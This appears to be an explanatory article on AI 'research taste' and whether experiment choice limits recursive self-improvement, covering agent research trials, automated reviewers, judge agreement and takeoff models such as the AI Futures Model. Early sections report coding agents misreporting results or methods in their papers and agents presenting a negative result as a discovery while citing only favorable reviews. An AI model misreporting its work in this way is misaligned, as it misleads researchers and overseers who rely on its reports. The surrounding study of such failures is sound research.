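Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. This agent did find a real dataset instead of relying on artificial ones. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

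Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have favored their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged them to present a negative result as a discovery. The core team also acknowledges that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These problems make the exact scores unreliable, but they don't explain why an agent stopped exploring after five hours when it had planned 42. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

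### Who judges the judge

One of the automatic reviewers those agents consulted, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting some early drafts. Both agents cited this in their final reports, although every other reviewer was much less favorable. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same tool on 200 papers submitted to ICLR. The tool gave accepted papers an average of 5.59 out of 10 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers. Given how widely the tool's scores vary, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.

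The human gap is partly built in, because the human scores helped decide which papers the conference accepted. The tool also reads only the manuscript, so it can't tell a good experiment from an invented one. Zhang and colleagues had three agents write 117 papers. When the models reviewing them had access to the code and logs, the average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Zhang and colleagues also inspected the files themselves and found that OpenAI's Codex had misreported the results or methods in 5% of its papers, Claude Code in 31% and Kimi Code in 77%.

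Testers can check whether a judge notices broken experiments by breaking some on purpose. Kanke had a model insert one defect into copies of ten experiments. The auditors caught eight of the ten and raised no false alarms about the originals. Nobody can plant a known amount of research value in the same way, so Kanke could check only whether the auditors agreed with each other. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

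κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. On research value, kappa was between 0.56 and 0.69 for each pair of auditors, which is moderate to fairly good. On novelty it was only 0.27. One judge called 93% of the experiments distinct from earlier work and the other 72%, so they would have agreed on about 69% by chance, and they agreed on about 77%. The count of 194 sound, valuable and new experiments depends on these labels.

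Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the judges were right, because models can share biases. Kanke found that an agent's ranking agreed more with judges from its own provider than with judges from others. Human judges would bring different biases, but the political scientists couldn't agree on what makes a good question, and the ten safety researchers behind TASTE at first agreed about as often as chance would predict. Even with better judges, an agent's choices would reveal its ability only if the agent was trying.

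A slower check is to see what the experiments lead to. For every experiment in rTaste, the agent described the larger study that a positive result would justify. Running a sample of those studies, including some that the auditors thought worthless, would show whether the auditors' ratings predict anything. As a next step, Kanke proposes giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own experiments, letting them change their plans after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget. That would supply the missing human baseline and make the ranking matter, though someone would still have to judge what each side had found.

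## Is choosing experiments the bottleneck on recursive self-improvement?

If AI systems take over most of the coding in AI research, something else will limit how fast the research goes. Some forecasters expect the limit to be the choice of experiments, since a lab has only so much computing power to run them. AI systems with better taste would then help to build more capable AI systems, which would have better taste still. The argument has five steps:

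1. Once coding is cheap, computing power and waiting time limit how many experiments a lab can run.
2. Progress then depends on how much the lab gets out of each experiment.
3. Researchers differ enough in taste to make a large difference to that.
4. The taste of AI systems improves as they become more capable in general.
5. It improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

Progress could speed up for a while without the last step, but it wouldn't keep speeding up on its own.

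### Waiting for experiments

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relied on an early version of this argument. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divided AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them, and counted interpreting the results as part of selection. They expected AI to master implementation first, because code is easy to check and there is plenty of it to train on. They imagined a "superhuman coder" that works 30 times as fast as a company's best programmer and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. They estimated that it would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only about five times as fast.

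Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows why so much of the gain disappears. If a part of the work that takes a share *p* of the time becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 80% of a project's time and becomes 100 times as fast, the project goes 4.8 times as fast. If coding takes half of the time, the same speedup makes the project only about twice as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland used similar reasoning, but they reached their figure by estimating several separate gains rather than by this calculation.

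The AI Futures Model replaced that forecast in December 2025. In this model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes, coding labour and computing power combine to produce experiments:

X = (αCᵖ + (1 − α)Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = −0.155

*X* is the rate at which the lab completes experiments. *C* is its computing power for experiments, raised to the power 0.65, and *L* is its coding labour, raised to the power of about 0.5. Both exponents are below 1 because extra processors and extra coders bring diminishing returns. Because *p* is negative, neither computing power nor coding labour can fully replace the other.

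If *α* is one half and the lab gets 100 times as much coding labour but no new processors, *X* rises only about 2.9-fold. Unlimited labour would raise it about 87-fold, but getting close to that would take an implausibly large amount of labour. The real ceiling is very uncertain, and the model's 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times. A lab near the bottom of that range would run short of computing power almost at once, while near the top, faster coding could drive progress for a long time.

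Labs spend heavily on experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. But heavy spending doesn't show how well extra labour could make up for a shortage of processors. Two of the paper's co-authors had tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

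The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected that the time needed to run experiments would hold back progress even if AI labour were abundant. They also thought that this labour could get much more out of the same processors, for example by running experiments at smaller scales, removing subtle bugs and stopping experiments early. They guessed that progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed how unsure they were. Some of these savings come from taste and some from careful implementation, so a shortage of computing power doesn't necessarily mean that a lab lacks taste.

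Computing power is not fixed either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Faster growth is difficult because factories and power stations take years to build, so the argument about taste matters most for progress that outpaces the chip supply.

### Does each experiment have to be well chosen?

In the AI Futures Model, research effort is taste, or how well a lab chooses experiments, multiplied by *X*. Doubling taste therefore doubles research effort, while doubling the lab's processors raises it by at most 57%, because of the 0.65 power.

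Anthropic has argued that AI research needs less taste than this suggests. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a task of this kind, making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

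An agent can evidently make a great deal of progress without a breakthrough. But it can time a small program quickly, so it loses little by trying a bad idea, whereas testing a new way to train a large model can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, and a lab can't try hundreds of variations. Anthropic says that large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. That supports the first step of the argument, and a bad choice wastes more when experiments are scarce.

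Anthropic also argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good taste, because each person could direct far more work. Suppose setting the direction takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI does everything else instantly. The researcher could then direct 20 times as much work, but that gain would happen only once. Further gains would require people to set directions faster or AI systems to start setting them. The lab would also need enough processors to run 20 times as many experiments, unless each experiment needed less computation.

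### How much taste varies

The AI Futures Model gives a median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, which means the second would make 3.7 times as much progress with the same experimental capacity. The model also assumes that each standard deviation of ability multiplies taste by the same factor, which works out to about 1.5.

The evidence for these numbers is thin. One of the model's developers cites a survey of 12 people, used to check whether taste rises as steeply near the top as over the whole upper half of the range. The ratio between the two slopes was 1.01 if the survey referred to a population of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if it referred to 100. The answers fit the assumed curve well, but they are opinions about how much researchers differ, not measurements. The developer suggested taking them "with a huge grain of salt".

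Experiments with agents show that differences of this size are at least possible. In TasteVal, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, but that multiplier also covers proposing and interpreting experiments. When Foster and colleagues changed only how an agent picked from its own proposals, the better method saved about nine of 24 hours, a multiplier of roughly 1.6.

The quality of the ideas on a list also limits how much a researcher can gain by choosing well from it. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the team's ideas would help, even perfect choices could succeed only five times as often as random ones. To do better, the researcher has to think of better experiments.

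*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* has to extend the human scale of research taste to AI systems far beyond it. On that scale, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median taste. One commenter had no idea whether such a researcher could find ideas that much better. Nobody can check, because a person that far above the median would be so rare that we wouldn't expect even one among everyone who has ever lived. The developers replied that the model includes limits on taste, and that they rely on taste multiplying steadily with each standard deviation mainly around the human range.

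The model may also give too little weight to the best researchers. It averages the taste of a company's researchers, and AI systems gradually replace those whose taste is worse than the AI's. But in practice, one person with excellent taste can set the direction for a hundred others, so replacing the weakest researchers might matter much less than replacing that person.

### Does taste come with general capability?

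In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already match or nearly match the best human researchers. They gave a 55% chance that the missing skills would require new training exercises, such as managing a team of agents or predicting the results of an experiment. They gave the remaining 30% to a deeper obstacle that would need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from much less data or without clear right answers. If the first coder fell short, they expected people working without AI help to need about four years to close the gap.

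The AI Futures Model instead links taste to effective compute, the computing power a lab would need to train an equally capable model with present-day methods. Its developers estimated the link from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various other measures. TasteVal provides more direct evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn compared its results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7-point rise in the index before GPT-5.2, and has doubled with every 4.6-point rise since. Taste has therefore risen along with general capability, but its growth rate per index point has more than tripled.

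Another commenter on the AI Futures forecast objects to treating taste as a general ability. In the commenter's view, researchers learn taste, a feel for the value of information, from experiments, and it goes out of date as the field moves on. If computing power limits the number of experiments, it also limits how fast anyone can acquire taste.

Suppose a lab runs the same number of experiments every month, and its taste in choosing them grows as some power of the total number it has run. Each month then adds a smaller percentage to the lab's experience. If ideas also get harder to find, the growth rate of the lab's software eventually falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. Progress continues, but it can't keep accelerating, however steeply taste rises with experience.

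AI systems may escape this limit by learning from far more results than any one person sees. A lab could train one model on the records of every experiment its agents had run. Kokotajlo suggests that learning from a fleet of deployed agents might make up for current models' need for so much data. But a model may learn little about large experiments from the records of much smaller ones.

Taste may also improve unevenly. Developers can most easily train a model on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and choosing a research question isn't one of them. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI quickly gets better at optimizing algorithms but not at most other work. The evidence in earlier sections is consistent with this. Opus 5.0's multiplier roughly halved when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues gave an open question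 abandoned their best ideas after weak tests.

A narrow system could still make a discovery with wide effects. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an agent that is only trying to raise a benchmark score but finds a way for models to learn from far less data. Anthropic answers that taste may be one more skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny.

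### Taste against harder ideas

Better taste speeds up research, but each improvement also uses up an easy idea. A simple formula shows which effect wins. Let *S* be software efficiency, which doubles when a lab needs half as much computing power to reach the same capability. Suppose that

growth rate of S = k × (taste × compute)ᵃ × S⁻ᵇ

Here *k* is a constant, *a* measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that better software also improves the AI's taste, so that taste equals *Sᵗ*. If compute stays fixed, then

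growth rate of S = constant × S^(a×t − b)

If *a* × *t* is greater than *b*, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates even without new processors. If *a* × *t* is less than *b*, progress slows down. If the two are equal, software efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.3, for example, taste has to improve by more than 23% each time software efficiency doubles for progress to accelerate.

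This is a simplification. It leaves out coding, human researchers, growth in computing power and any limit on how good software can get. The AI Futures Model includes all of these and separates taste from the rate of experiments:

growth rate of S = taste × X × S⁻ᵝ

If *X* and the computing power for training stay fixed, progress accelerates when *t* is greater than *β*. This is the same condition as before, with *a* set to 1 and *β* in place of *b*. The model's developers call the result a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes the research speed-up from AI double faster and faster.

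With Eli Lifland's median parameters, *t* is 0.248 and *β* is 0.315, so there is no such singularity. Software efficiency has to rise about 16-fold before taste doubles, when it would have to double with every ninefold rise just to keep the pace steady. The length of each doubling compared with the one before it is

2^(β/t − 1) = 1.21

If the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take about 14 and 18 months. But the parameters are so uncertain that doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, they sped up at least as sharply as in AI 2027, where each doubling took about two-thirds as long as the last. At that rate, a first doubling of 12 months would be followed by one of eight months and one of just over five. Infinitely many doublings would fit into three years, though real software would reach some limit first.

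The simulations often end in superintelligence even without a taste-only singularity, because computing power keeps growing and coding also improves. In Lifland's median simulation, superintelligence arrives about five years after coding is fully automated.

Most of the difference from AI 2027 comes from the estimate of *t*. In the older forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland worked backwards from their guess of how long it would take people to improve a superhuman coder into a superhuman researcher. In the new one, the developers separately estimated how fast taste improves and how fast ideas get harder to find. This produced a slower takeoff, even though they used a fairly optimistic figure for the effect of research on software.

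### What TasteVal's trend would change

Until October 2026, forecasters had no direct measurement of how fast AI taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of that rate into the AI Futures Model, kept Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2026 values for the other parameters, and ran 10,000 simulations.

| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Index points for each doubling of taste | about 8 | 4.6 |
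| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend will continue, that the trend applies to research on thousands of processors as well as on one, and that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as the skills TasteVal measures.

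The measurement is also less precise than the table suggests. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes the 8 behind Kokotajlo's 51%. TasteVal therefore suggests a higher chance of a singularity, but it can't rule out Kokotajlo's rate. The rate before GPT-5.2, 15.7 points per doubling, would have suggested a lower chance.

The trend may not transfer to larger research projects either. The multiplier may have risen so fast partly because extra computing time adds little to the scores on these eight tasks. The same lead would produce a smaller multiplier in research where extra computing time helps more.

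TasteVal's multiplier suits the model well in one respect, because it measures time saved on the same hardware, and doubling taste in the model also doubles the speed of research. But real labs run many experiments in parallel. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel experiments is probably growing even faster, though they haven't measured it.

### What it would take for progress to sustain itself

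Cunningham and colleagues study the same feedback without treating taste separately. They ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour or computing power. In their main calculation, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort, allowing for ideas getting harder to find
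- how much research effort increases with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- how many points the index rises as algorithms improve

They put the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency. The second must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.154, so each extra point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

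Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. They start from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 16 points above the best Claude model of that time, and Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate was very likely too high, which would make the true figure lower. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest models may add more per point than the earlier ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

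Better taste adds a second route to acceleration, because it makes each unit of experimental computing produce more progress. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, the gain is about 0.151 per point, or 15%. Jaffe and Sherburn add this to the model, weighted by the share of research spending that goes on experiments directed by AI. The condition becomes

0.151 × (share spent on experiments) + γ × (share spent on AI researchers) > 0.154

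"AI researchers" here means the computing power that runs the agents, and *γ* is how much more work each unit of that computing power does when the index rises by one point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate *γ* at 0.15 to 0.3. The table shows the *γ* needed for a few ways of dividing the money.

| Human researchers | AI researchers | Experiments | γ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.16 |
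| 0% | 5% | 95% | 0.21 |
| 33% | 47% | 20% | 0.27 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.31 |

With no spending on people, progress sustains itself over most of the estimated range of *γ*. If people still take a third of the money, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30%. Spending on people weakens the feedback because people, unlike agents, don't improve with each new model. A third is a realistic share for recent years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models.

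The calculation also assumes that the earlier estimates of *γ* don't already include taste. If they do, it counts part of the improvement twice.

Taste alone falls just short in this model, even if a lab spends everything on experiments, because 0.151 is less than 0.154. The AI Futures Model is much more favorable to taste. In the simple formula's terms, Cunningham and colleagues put *a/b* at about 1, while Lifland's median *β* implies about 3. At least part of the gap comes from how the models count research effort. The AI Futures Model discounts extra processors and coders, so its measure of research effort has grown more slowly than the inputs themselves, and each unit of effort appears to have achieved more. It does not discount a doubling of taste in this way. Whether better choices are really worth more than the same increase in processors therefore matters as much to the forecast as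 how fast taste is improving.

### Limits that better taste might not remove

Some improvements in algorithms pay off only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that most algorithmic progress in AI has favored large scales. They describe an extreme version:

capability = min(A, T) × T

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the lab gets more processors. An AI system with perfect taste in choosing experiments could therefore keep finding improvements that its lab couldn't use.

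But labs may have found methods suited to large scales because they were planning larger training runs. A lab whose computing power had stopped growing would have a reason to look for other methods, and an AI system with good taste might find them. The past record can't show how many such methods exist.

Progress can also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes the first 100 times as efficient. The total cost falls by slightly less than half, and improving the first process further saves almost nothing. Some processes also have a natural limit. Software that already uses 50% of a processor's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly exhausts the improvements it is good at finding and then progress slows.

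Forecasters surveyed before these models appeared thought a large acceleration was unlikely. According to METR (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In a note published by METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill list shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fade. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a rapid acceleration that lasts.

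AI companies could narrow the disagreement with their own experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of each. Neither method would isolate the effect of taste, but a company could do so by giving several teams the same agents and processors and varying only who chooses the experiments.
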